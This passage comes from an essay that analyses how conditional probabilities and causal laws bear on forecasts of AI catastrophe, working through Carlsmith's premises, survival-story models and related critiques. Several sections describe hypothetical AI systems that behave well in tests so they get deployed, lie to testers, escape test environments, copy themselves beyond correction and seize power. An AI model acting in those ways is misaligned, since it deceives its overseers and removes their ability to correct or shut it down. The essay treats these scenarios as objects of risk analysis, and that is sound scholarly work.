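In the example, B is the woman's age group. The formula gives the right answer only if nothing else influences both smoking and death once age is fixed. If poverty does, B has to include poverty too. Adjusting for too many factors can also give a wrong answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots too. A researcher who wants the pill's overall effect must not hold pregnancy fixed,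 since preventing pregnancy is part of what the pill does. Researchers can't tell from statistics alone whether a third factor influences the supposed cause, as age does, or is influenced by it, as pregnancy is.

According to *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn 2016), Woodward takes the equations in a causal model to summarize what would happen under various interventions, while Pearl takes them to describe mechanisms that explain why it would happen. If Pearl is right, knowing a mechanism is a reason to expect the same result in cases that nobody has tried, as long as the mechanism stays intact. A defender of premise (1) needs a reason of this kind, since nobody can run trials on the whole world.

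Premise (1) can be about observing C or about bringing it about, and the two probabilities may be far apart. Suppose that safety tests on a new AI system have an even chance of going well, and that catastrophe would follow release 2% of the time if they go well and 30% of the time if they go badly. If companies release only systems that do well in tests, P(K | release) is 2%. But P(K | do(release)) is 16%, the average of the two, because a government that ordered release regardless of the results would release a system that tested badly half the time. The forecaster needs the 2%, since the probability that C and K both occur is P(K | C) × P(C). The government needs the 16% if it is considering such an order before the tests are done.

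"Not C" can be just as ambiguous. Hitchcock discusses a golfer who slices her shot, but the ball bounces off a tree and into the hole. Her slice made a hole-in-one less likely than a clean shot would have, but more likely than if she had not swung at all. He concludes that causal claims are true or false relative to a particular alternative. A company that says releasing its system makes catastrophe less likely than if a careless rival released one first, and critics who say it makes catastrophe more likely than if nobody released one, could therefore both be right.

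### "Other things being equal"

Most laws outside fundamental physics have exceptions. A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy and higher demand raises prices, but other factors can prevent either effect. Scientists often hedge such laws with "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*), which can mean either that other factors stay constant or that they are absent (*Ceteris Paribus Laws*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011).

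John Stuart Mill thought economists were right to reason as if people cared only about wealth, even though no economist had ever believed it. He argued that when several causes act together, one has to study each separately and then combine the results. He held that causal laws state tendencies, since other causes can always counteract the one under study. His follower John Elliot Cairnes wrote that the doctrines of economics assert "not what will take place, but what would or what tends to take place". For example, higher demand for wheat tends to raise its price even in a year when a huge harvest brings the price down.

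On this reading, premise (1) might be true as a claim about a tendency even if a catastrophe never happens. For the same reason, knowing the tendency is not enough to make a forecast. A forecaster also has to know which other causes will be present and how they combine.

Cartwright later argued that regular behaviour appears only where there is a *nomological machine*, a stable arrangement of parts with stable capacities, such as a clock or the solar system, in surroundings that don't interfere too much. Without one, she thinks, there may be no law about what happens, even in physics. One of her examples, taken from Otto Neurath, is a banknote that the wind blows across a city square. Many philosophers reply that the laws of mechanics apply to the banknote just as they do to a planet, and that we merely lack the data to use them. On either view, a forecaster without the data can't reliably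 predict where the banknote will go. A controlled test of an AI model resembles a nomological machine much more than the world economy does, so a regularity found in the test may not hold outside it.

The main objection to "other things being equal" is that it makes laws empty. John Earman and John Roberts claimed in 1999 that nobody had given a persuasive account of what makes such laws true or of how evidence could count for or against them. The list of possible exceptions has no obvious end. For example, a thread breaks if it carries more weight than it can bear, unless a magnet is holding the weight up, and ruling out magnets still leaves everything else that might support the weight. Strevens (2012), in *Ceteris Paribus Hedges*, notes that some writers think the full statement of such a law might have to be infinitely long. If nobody can finish the list, "cracked dams fail, other things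 being equal" may be trivially true, because any cracked dam that holds can be counted as an exception.

Whether a law that allows exceptions can be tested depends on how its defenders treat the exceptions. Suppose an engineer claims that cracked dams fail, other things being equal, but eight of twenty cracked dams held. If she insists that other things were not equal in those eight cases, and her only evidence is that the dams held, then no observation could count against her law. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey suggest that whoever asserts such a law promises to be able to name what interfered in each case. If she finds that all eight reservoirs were half empty, she can predict that cracked dams with full reservoirs will nearly always fail. Other engineers can test this prediction because they can measure the water level beforehand.

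In *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, Hüttemann (2014) replies to Earman and Roberts that physicists don't need to list disturbing factors, because they have methods for dealing with them. For instance, an experimenter who can't remove the air can calculate its drag and allow for it. This is a good answer for physics, but it is less helpful in economics or politics, where nobody has a reliable way to subtract the effects of a war.

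A causal law needs less hedging if it gives a probability. "60% of cracked dams fail within ten years" allows for the dams that hold. But the 60% still depends on background conditions. If operators started keeping all the region's reservoirs half empty, the old figure would no longer apply.

The claim that misaligned agents will probably cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough is empty unless its defenders specify in advance what "capable enough" means, in terms that people can check without waiting for the catastrophe. Otherwise, they can respond to every year without a catastrophe by saying that the agents weren't capable enough yet.

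### Raising a probability without making it high

Suppose a chemical multiplies the risk of a rare disease by ten, from 0.01% to 0.1%. Among 10,000 people exposed to it, about ten will get the disease instead of one. The causal law is true, and it could be a good reason to ban the chemical. Yet a prediction that a given exposed person won't get the disease will be right 99.9% of the time.

Statisticians can measure the strength of an association by the ratio of the two probabilities or by the difference between them. The chemical has a ratio of 10 and a difference of 0.09 percentage points. A crack in a dam has a similar ratio, 12, but a difference of 55 points. An outcome can also be very probable given C even if C hardly affects it, as when C raises its probability from 90% to 91%.

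Premise (1) requires catastrophe to be *probable* given C. Evidence that C raises the probability of catastrophe, even tenfold, doesn't establish this unless we also know how probable catastrophe is without C. Doctors can get this baseline for lung cancer by counting cases among non-smokers, but there is no such count for the permanent disempowerment of humanity. A small probability of a vast harm may well justify precautions, but someone who argues for precautions that way should not also claim that the harm is likely.

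### From the law to a single case

A law about smoking and cancer doesn't settle what caused one person's illness. In an example of Hitchcock's, two gunmen shoot at a vase, each with an independent 50% chance of hitting it, so the probability that the vase breaks is 75%. The first man hits it and the second misses. The second man's shot raised the probability that the vase would break from 50% to 75%, but it didn't break the vase. This is a serious problem for defining the cause of a particular event as whatever raised its probability. It matters much less for prediction, because someone betting on the vase beforehand needs only the 75%.

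Predictions about single cases face a different problem. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives results for 700 patients who had kidney stones removed, half by open surgery and half through a small puncture. A new patient with a small stone (under two centimetres across) who is about to have open surgery fits four groups with different success rates: 80.3% for all patients, 78.0% for those who had open surgery, 88.2% for those with small stones, and 93.1% for those with small stones who had open surgery. A *reference class* is the set of cases used to estimate the probability for a single case, and the *reference class problem* is that different classes give different probabilities.

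Carl Hempel's solution, from the 1960s, was to require people to use the narrowest class in which their evidence places the case, ignoring subdivisions that make no difference to the probability. In his example, a patient has a streptococcal infection. Nearly everyone with such an infection recovers after taking penicillin, but almost nobody does if the strain is resistant to penicillin. A doctor who knows that the strain is resistant must not use the first law, even though it is true. For the kidney patient, Hempel's rule gives 93.1%.

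But if she is also 81 years old and diabetic, perhaps none of the 87 patients with small stones who had open surgery was like her. With enough detail, the narrowest class contains only her, and there are no statistics for it. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. More than one class may qualify, because there may be good figures for diabetics and for people over eighty but none for diabetics over eighty.

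Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem also affects people who don't define probabilities as frequencies. Someone who believes in propensities has to choose which features of the situation define the set-up, and someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief faces a similar choice, unless almost any belief is allowed. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. There is then one probability of success given open surgery and another given open surgery and a small stone, and neither is more real than the other. As he recognizes, the patient still has to decide which one to use.

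Causal knowledge narrows the choice of population. Cartwright wanted to divide populations only by the causes of the outcome, so a surgeon can ignore the patient's hair colour but not the size of the stone. But this does not supply the missing figures for elderly diabetics. The problem is much worse for a catastrophe that AI might cause. One might compare advanced AI to earlier technologies, hardly any of which threatened human survival, or to the arrival of strangers with far better weapons, which has often gone badly for the people already there. Which comparison is better depends on what causes such disasters, and people who disagree about AI largely disagree about that.

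Someone who does know the chance for the case at hand can apply the principle of Lewis's that Schaffer used in his argument about determinism. Lewis called it the *Principal Principle*. In symbols,

Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x,

where Cr is a reasonable initial degree of confidence and E is any further *admissible* evidence, which bears on A only by bearing on its chance. The principle doesn't apply to inadmissible evidence, which bears on the outcome more directly. If a coin had a one-half chance of landing heads at noon, someone who saw it land heads should no longer be only 50% confident. A reliable message from the future would also be inadmissible.

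Ordinary warning signs, by contrast, are reasons to revise the estimate of the chance, even if that estimate came from a well-tested law. If the kidney patient's heart falters during the operation, her surgeon should stop being 93.1% confident of success. This is consistent with the principle, because the chance of success has itself fallen. The same reasoning applies when an AI system deceives its testers.

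### What a prediction about one event needs

Engineers who build the first dam of a new design have no record of failures for it, but they have well-tested laws about how concrete cracks and how water pressure increases with depth. To calculate a probability of failure from these laws, they need figures for how much each factor affects the risk, not just the knowledge that cracks raise it. They also need reason to think that the laws still hold when the dam's parts act together, and that nothing unusual about this dam changes the probability.

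They don't need to know every background condition. Suppose that a crack of a certain size gives the new dam a 60% probability of failing if the reservoir is full and 10% if it is half empty, and that the engineers think it is 70% likely to be full, whether or not there is a crack. Given such a crack, the probability of failure is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

If they have no idea how full the reservoir will be, all they can say is that the probability is between 10% and 60%.

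Suppose the catastrophe K is 60% probable given C when nobody monitors the agents, and 10% probable when somebody does. Then "C makes K probable" is true only if nobody monitors them. To apply the law to the actual future, a defender of premise (1) likewise needs a probability that people will be monitoring the agents if C comes about.

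## From a conditional probability to a forecast

A well-supported value for P(K | C) isn't yet a forecast. A forecaster also needs the probability that C will hold, and the probability of catastrophe if it doesn't. The *law of total probability* combines the three:

P(K) = P(K | C) × P(C) + P(K | not C) × P(not C).

For the hundred old dams, if C is a crack and K is a failure, the law gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.16, which matches the count of 16 failures. It has to match, because every dam that failed either had a crack or didn't.

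Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a catastrophe is 50% likely if companies deploy very capable agents whose goals conflict with what people want, that they are 10% likely to deploy them, and that a catastrophe is 1% likely if they don't. Then

P(K) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.05 + 0.009 = 0.059,

or 5.9%. Anyone who quotes the 50% as a forecast overstates the danger more than eightfold.

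The last term is easy to neglect, but it is small here only because P(K | not C) is just 1%. Since P(not C) is 90%, each extra percentage point on P(K | not C) adds 0.9 points to the forecast, while each extra point on P(K | C) adds only 0.1. A forecaster who thinks C is improbable should therefore pay close attention to the risk of catastrophe without it. If C covers only misaligned agents, for example, the last term includes every catastrophe that people cause by misusing well-behaved systems in a world without such agents. A forecaster who knew nothing about P(K | not C) could say only that P(K) is between 5% and 95%, which is an imprecise probability.

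The law also works with more than two cases, as long as exactly one of them must hold. Adding up the probabilities of different routes to disaster gives too high a total when the routes overlap. If loss of control has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, misuse has a 4% chance, and there is a 1% chance that both do, the total is 9% rather than 10%.

### Chains of probable steps

Few people estimate P(K | C) directly. They usually argue that C makes some intermediate event probable, and that this event makes K probable. This reasoning is plausible but invalid, because both claims can be true even when K is improbable given C.

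Suppose engineers have records of 1,000 storms at dams with flood alarms.

| | Storms | Reservoir full | Dam overflowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm sounded | 100 | 90 | 5 |
| No alarm | 900 | 410 | 395 |
| All storms | 1,000 | 500 | 400 |

Dams overflowed only when their reservoirs were full. The reservoir was full 90 of the 100 times the alarm sounded, and the dam overflowed 400 of the 500 times the reservoir was full. Yet the dam overflowed only 5 of the 100 times the alarm sounded, because the operators heard the alarm and opened the gates. The 80% overflow rate for full reservoirs comes mostly from storms in which nobody had any warning.

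The weaker relation of raising a probability can fail in the same way. An alarm raises the probability that the reservoir is full, and a full reservoir raises the probability of an overflow. But an alarm lowers the probability of an overflow from about 44% to 5%.

The inference would work if the state of the reservoir screened off the alarm from the overflow. With A for the alarm, F for a full reservoir and O for an overflow, the condition is

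P(O | A and F) = P(O | F), and likewise for "not F".

The probability of an overflow after an alarm would then be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 72%. Because the condition fails here, the engineers have to use P(O | A and F), which is 5 out of 90. Multiplying that by 0.9 gives the correct probability, 5%.

This second method always works, however many steps there are. For three steps,

P(A and B and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(D | A and B).

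The steps don't have to be independent, but each probability must be estimated on the assumption that all the earlier steps have occurred, which is difficult. For example, someone who uses today's systems to estimate how often people manage to shut down a misbehaving AI system is using the bottom row of the table, when the argument may need the top row.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes the best-known argument of this form. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

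| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in such ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
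| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith called this estimate highly unstable, and a year later he put the figure above 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his argument. The numbers in the table are therefore one analyst's estimates from 2021.

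They are still useful for showing how sensitive such a product is. Lowering every premise by ten percentage points gives

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 1.6%.

Raising every premise by ten points, except the last, which can only go up to 100%, gives

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7%.

Two people whose probabilities for each premise differ by at most twenty percentage points can reach forecasts that differ by a factor of eight. Probably no one can estimate these probabilities to within ten points.

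The premises don't matter equally. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 50% increases the product by a quarter, to 6.4%, while lowering premise 6 by the same amount reduces it only to 4.6%. In general, a change of ten points has more effect on a low probability than on a high one. Premises 3 and 5, at 40% each, are where further evidence would change the result most. Putting both at 60% would more than double it, to 11.6%, with no change of mind about how fast AI will progress. (Carlsmith's own revision need not have come about that way.)

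Because the premises are separate, other people can assign their own probabilities to them. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith describes how Good Judgment, a forecasting organization, asked people with strong forecasting records to do so.

Carlsmith is worried about systems that do well in tests. He doesn't expect anyone to deploy a system that obviously fails to do what they want, since it would be of little use. He imagines scientists who have bred chimpanzees smarter than people and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees design vaccines and military strategies in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about being helpful for its own sake, and would seize power in some circumstances. During a pandemic, or when a rival country was already using them, it would be very hard for everyone to refuse their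 help, and each new use would give them more influence outside the laboratory.

This makes premise 4 more probable given premise 3 than it might be otherwise. A system with the goal of being deployed has a reason to behave well in tests, so passing them is weaker evidence of its safety than it would be for a system that wasn't trying to pass. The developer's evidence of safety is therefore weakest in the cases where it matters most.

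Premise 5 depends on whether people can correct the problem. This is sometimes easy, as when a laboratory sees a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be much harder to remove a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. Carlsmith doesn't assume that AI progress will suddenly speed up, or that a single system will come to dominate the others. He points out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with humans even though no single human rules the world.

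The events in premise 4 could make correction either easier or harder. A trillion dollars of damage would alarm any government. Carlsmith also expects *warning shots*, earlier cases in which people catch weaker systems lying or breaking out of test environments. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who thought that if progress is gradual, people should notice the problem well before it is catastrophic, and presumably won't carry on building systems that keep failing. Such warnings correspond to the alarm in the table of storms. If Garfinkel is right, premise 5 should have a low probability given premise 4, even if an AI system that caught people unprepared would probably defeat them.

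Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be too optimistic. Penalizing a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts to gain power would fail, so warning shots could become rarer without the systems becoming safer. Even if everyone cautious knew about the danger, others might go ahead for profit or military advantage. He compares this to climate change, which decades of scientific agreement have not solved. His 40% for premise 5 is a judgment about how these considerations balance, and no count of past cases could replace it.

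### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start instead from the ways humanity could survive. Their four survival stories are a technical plateau (the science proves too hard), a cultural plateau (humanity bans the research), alignment (powerful systems have safe goals) and oversight (people detect and disable the dangerous ones). They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Humanity survives if any one of the four works, so the probability of destruction is the probability that all four fail. The probability of each failure is again conditional on the earlier failures.

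They work out the result for several imaginary people.

| Chance that each story succeeds | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | “Alignment fan” | “Cultural plateau fan” |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
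| Humanity destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 65.6% | 21.6% | 47.9% |

The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does and ends up with a probability of destruction 6,561 times lower. Multiplying the probabilities compounds the disagreement, as it did with Carlsmith's premises.

The moderate optimist's 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5%, but this is a coincidence. Carlsmith's estimate covers the period up to 2070, while the survival stories have to hold for a few thousand years.

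Despite the spread, the three philosophers conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who thinks the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance to keep the probability of destruction below 5%. They consider this a strong commitment, but 75% is not extreme confidence. A person who has looked at the evidence and thinks alignment is 90% likely to succeed gets a 2% probability of destruction. The calculation is useful for showing how confident a sceptic has to be, but it can't show that she is wrong to be that confident.

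In one of several replies published by philosophers, Svarc argues that the paper gives no good reason to doubt alignment. Nation-states have conflicting goals and favour some people over others, yet nobody would conclude that they are going to destroy humanity without a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and leaders who might use them. Like Thorstad, he doubts that wanting some power means wanting enough to destroy humanity. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more isn't always better for him overall.

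Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never claimed alignment would certainly fail, and that these considerations only need to take a few percentage points off its chance of success. They add that peace between states relies partly on deterrence, which requires the two sides to have roughly comparable power. They also break Svarc's missing step into three: how likely AI systems are to seek power, how likely people are to treat them very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is given both. This approach is reasonable, but they concede much of his point, because losing a few percentage points would not turn someone who was 95% confident in alignment into a pessimist.

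Vredenburgh has a more basic objection to the model. She uses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which come from a single event such as a nuclear war, and accumulative risks, which weaken many connected systems until a shock makes them collapse. Her example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis, which no single bank causes and in which the banks look sound until their reserves fall below a critical level. If AI could harm humanity in this way, a technical plateau might not prevent it, because widespread use of fairly modest systems could do the damage. The cheese slices would then not work as the model requires, because humanity could perish even if one of them held.

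The authors reply that if modest systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years, they would count as "extremely powerful", so this would not be a technical plateau. The arithmetic then holds, but only because of how they define the term. Anyone who filled in the first row of the table by estimating how likely scientists are to fail to build superhuman machines has to lower that estimate.

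### Lower and upper bounds

Dung distinguishes survival stories from "destruction stories" like Carlsmith's, and notes that the two methods err in opposite directions. A destruction story describes a particular route to catastrophe and may leave out others, so it gives a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. A list of survival stories gives an upper bound, because it may leave out other ways to survive.

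His example of an overlooked way to survive is a world with many superhuman systems that don't obey people, where none can take over because the others would stop it. This resembles the reason no individual human has destroyed humanity. He says adding an "anything else" story to the list would not help, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they haven't thought of.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound, and are willing to add a fifth story about many competing systems. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They give the example of a friend who might miss your party. You can list illness, a better party and a babysitter who cancels, and it would be odd if he stayed away for some other reason. This is convincing for parties because everyone has had friends fail to turn up, but there is less reason to think the list of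 stories about AI is nearly complete, since nobody has experience of civilizations surviving powerful AI.

The bounds hold only if the estimates behind them are right. Carlsmith's product is a lower bound on the risk if his six probabilities are correct, but if premise 3 should be at 10% instead of 40%, his route contributes 1.3%. Dung suggests using the bounds to check the estimates. If someone's lower bound is higher than her upper bound, she knows before 2070 that at least one of her estimates is wrong.

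### How dividing an argument moves the answer

In practice, the number of steps an argument is divided into changes the forecast, because people's estimates of the conditional probabilities aren't accurate enough. If all the estimates were right, two steps and ten steps would give the same product.

Suppose someone is reluctant to give any uncertain claim a probability above 80%. Her forecast can be at most 64% with two steps, 26% with six and 11% with ten, although the catastrophe is the same in each case. Critics call this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The error grows if she also forgets to take the earlier steps as given. For premise 5, she should imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, but it is tempting to keep imagining the present one.

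Carlsmith acknowledged the worry when discussing his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. But he also pointed out the opposite danger, that someone who doesn't divide a claim into parts may not notice how many things have to be true at once. A detailed story about how AI takes over can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely.

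The choice of which outcome to describe as a series of conditions joined by "and" can also bias the result. Carlsmith's premises and the survival stories both treat catastrophe as requiring several things to go wrong together. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI researcher Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks this number is much too low. One of his concerns was that it might be more natural to break the risk into alternatives joined by "or" than into conditions joined by "and". *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly criticizes the report for focusing on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

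If catastrophe requires four things to happen, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If safety requires four such things instead, the probability of safety is 41% and the probability of catastrophe is 59%. People who habitually say "80%" for anything that sounds plausible will therefore be more or less pessimistic depending on the question's wording. Which wording is better depends on whether a single failure would be fatal or there would be other chances to recover.

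Multiplying the probabilities of the premises leaves out routes to catastrophe that don't satisfy all of them. For instance, if safe systems were not much harder to build, premise 3 would be false, but one careless company might still cause a catastrophe with a powerful system. A commenter on the draft report quotes Carlsmith as willing to add perhaps "a percentage point or two" for scenarios that involve power-seeking but don't fit all the premises. Even then, the figure would not include misuse by people, which needs a separate estimate. The same commenter objected that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was a lot of confidence. This doesn't refute the estimate, since people are rightly more than 95% confident about many things, but a claim that disaster is unlikely also needs support.

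Finally, the steps may depend on one another. If four safeguards each fail half the time, independently, the probability that all four fail is 6.25%, the moderate optimist's figure. If they all fail together whenever governments don't take the problem seriously, and that happens half the time, the probability is 50%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne claim that each survival story faces separate difficulties, but grant that some are shared. For example, AI systems in conflict with humanity would be hard both to align and to oversee.

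They give an example of safeguards that work against each other. In 2030, an AI system could destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it. Since no disaster has happened, nobody bans further research. Ten years later, a much more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The success of oversight caused the cultural plateau to fail. Someone who estimated the chance of a ban from how people react to disasters, and the chance of oversight from how well it prevents them, would have counted both safeguards even though only one was available at a time.

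### When certain premises become probable

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, develop this worry into an argument that safety measures do more harm than good. They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. You shouldn't give it to her, because it is better for her to fall now and break a few bones than to fall later and die. They then replace the climber with AI systems of growing power, the fall with a safety failure that directly kills at least 10,000 people, and the chalk with safety measures that postpone the first failure.

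In the original version, it is certain that there will be a fall, that a higher fall is worse, and that the chalk will make the fall higher. If all three are true, refusing the chalk gives a better outcome however things turn out. We can conclude this without estimating any probabilities or knowing how much worse a higher fall is.

The paper then offers a version it calls non-deterministic, though this version concerns uncertainty, not whether the laws of nature are deterministic. There may be spikes and pillows on the ground, so some high falls do less damage than some low ones. The argument is now that chalk raises the *expected* height of the first fall, that a greater expected height means greater expected harm, and that you shouldn't do what you expect to make things worse.

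This requires more than the first version did, because a higher average fall does not always mean greater expected harm. Suppose that without chalk, the climber falls from 1 metre nine times in ten and from 20 metres one time in ten, so her average fall is from 2.9 metres. With chalk, she always falls from 4 metres. The chalk raises the expected height, but if only the 20-metre fall could kill her, it also saves her life one time in ten. A safety measure could similarly postpone the typical AI failure while ruling out the rare failure of a very powerful system. To exclude such cases, the paper adds an assumption in a footnote that the ranking of actions by expected height must match their ranking by expected harm. This was obvious when outcomes were certain, but it needs evidence when they are probabilistic.

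The non-deterministic version still assumes that a failure is certain. If failure is only probable, the conclusion can reverse. Suppose a low fall does 10 units of harm and a high fall does 50. If she will fall either way, chalk raises the harm from 10 to 50. If she will certainly fall without chalk but has only a 10% chance of falling with it, chalk lowers the expected harm from 10 to 5. With those same chances, chalk would raise the expected harm if a high fall did more than 100 units.

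The argument needs either a near-certain failure or harm that grows faster than safety improves. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne try to defend both. They argue that every safety mechanism depends on fallible people and devices, that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, and that there will be periods when dangerous abilities exceed the means of controlling them. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but weaker reasons to think that one is certain during the period that any particular safety measure affects. A measure that only delays failure by ten years may be worth having if people use the time well. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss the related reply that people may learn from failures. They present their argument as a puzzle, and it is a good one, but it also shows how much an argument about the future can depend on the word "certain".

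### From "if" to "when"

In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained about a similar change in debates over nanotechnology. A writer begins with "if this technology became possible" and goes on to describe consequences that demand attention now. By the end of the discussion, the reader is worrying about the consequences as though the technology were on its way, though nobody has argued that it is. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". (Karl Popper had earlier contrasted conditional scientific predictions with unconditional prophecies about history.)

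In the example at the start, the foreshortening replaces P(C) = 0.1 with P(C) = 1, which raises the forecast from 5.9% to 50%. A report can have this effect without stating the false number, just by spending one sentence on whether C will come about and fifty pages on what would follow.

Nordmann rightly objects to arguments that treat an uncertain condition as if it will arise, but his objection doesn't show that people should ignore improbable conditions. Carlsmith avoids the mistake Nordmann describes by also multiplying by the probabilities that the dangerous conditions will arise. People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a condition won't arise because it is uncertain.

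Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who quote Nordmann, reviewed the academic literature on AI and existential risk to find out what its authors take for granted. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and items that were not mainly about the subject, they had 81 peer-reviewed papers, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They looked at how the papers define AI and risk, deal with time and probability, and discuss material, institutional and economic background conditions.

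They report many bold claims with little support, including models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of when disaster will strike. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics, the power of large technology companies or how societies might respond. This is a serious gap because the probability of a catastrophe given powerful AI depends on these background conditions. If an author doesn't specify them, readers can't tell which conditional probability to assess, and two readers may disagree only because they have imagined different conditions.

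Some papers also include unnecessary assumptions in the condition. Bareis and colleagues found that a considerable share of the papers linked loss of control to AI systems becoming conscious or self-aware. One author supposed that AI would develop motives when it realized it was mortal. If C includes consciousness, P(C) may be very low, and sceptics can dismiss the whole argument by denying that machines could be conscious. Carlsmith's premises don't mention consciousness, so this objection doesn't apply to them.

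The review is limited as evidence about the whole debate because it covers only peer-reviewed work and, as it acknowledges, leaves out the blogs, books and commentaries where much of the discussion takes place. It is also openly unsympathetic to predictions of existential risk. Even if it is right about all 81 papers, it shows that those papers give poor support for a forecast of catastrophe, not that catastrophe is improbable. It recommends paying less attention to the worst possible consequences and more to the conditions that would have to hold first, which is sound advice for anyone trying to estimate P(C).

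They go too far, though, in holding that such scenarios can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged for plausibility. Many parts of a scenario can be tested, even if a complete scenario can't be. The failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki breaks a path to extinction into such parts, which it treats as a series of transitions. Something hazardous begins, it has effects in the real world, these spread widely, people fail to stop them, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each transition needs its own empirical or theoretical argument. For example, tests showing that AI systems deceive their users support a claim about how a path might begin, but provide almost no evidence about whether survivors could recover.

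A gradual loss of human power would follow a different path, possibly without any disaster. People would hand over important decisions to AI systems, lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic way of getting it back. Evidence that companies delegate a lot of work to AI supports only the first step. People who delegate a decision may still be able to take it back, so anyone forecasting this outcome has to explain why people would lose that ability.

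Suppose a path has six transitions. Good evidence puts three of them at 90% each, while the evidence about the other three allows anything from 10% to 90% for each. The probability of the whole path is then between 0.07% and 53%. Research on the three uncertain transitions would narrow this range, whereas more evidence about the first three would hardly change it. This is a practical reason for listing each transition separately.

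Sienicki and Sienicki don't multiply probabilities themselves. They say that some transitions may happen at the same time, that a path may start partway along, and that different paths may share the same weaknesses. Blocking one transition therefore reduces the risk from that path but may leave others open. They also say that a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control doesn't prove that control is inadequate, because there may still be a comfortable margin. They add that the gap may already be too wide even if it isn't growing.

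## When the outcome can be predicted although the path cannot

If nearly all paths lead to the same outcome, a forecaster can predict it without estimating every transition along the way. For example, we know that an ice cube will melt in hot water without having to multiply the probabilities of molecular collisions.

### Hard calls and easy calls

In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI claim that the outcome of superhuman AI can be predicted although the path to it cannot. A *hard call* is a prediction that depends on details nobody can know, while an *easy call* comes out the same whatever the details are. Predicting which numbers will win the lottery is a hard call, but predicting that your ticket will lose is an easy one. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes their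 remark that in much of physics nobody can calculate the exact path, "but we know where almost all paths lead".

Adler, in a review that shares the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writes that they don't claim to know when or how anyone will build superintelligence (AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task), or what steps it would take to defeat people. They compare it to the chess program Stockfish, whose moves you can't predict, although you can predict that it will beat you.

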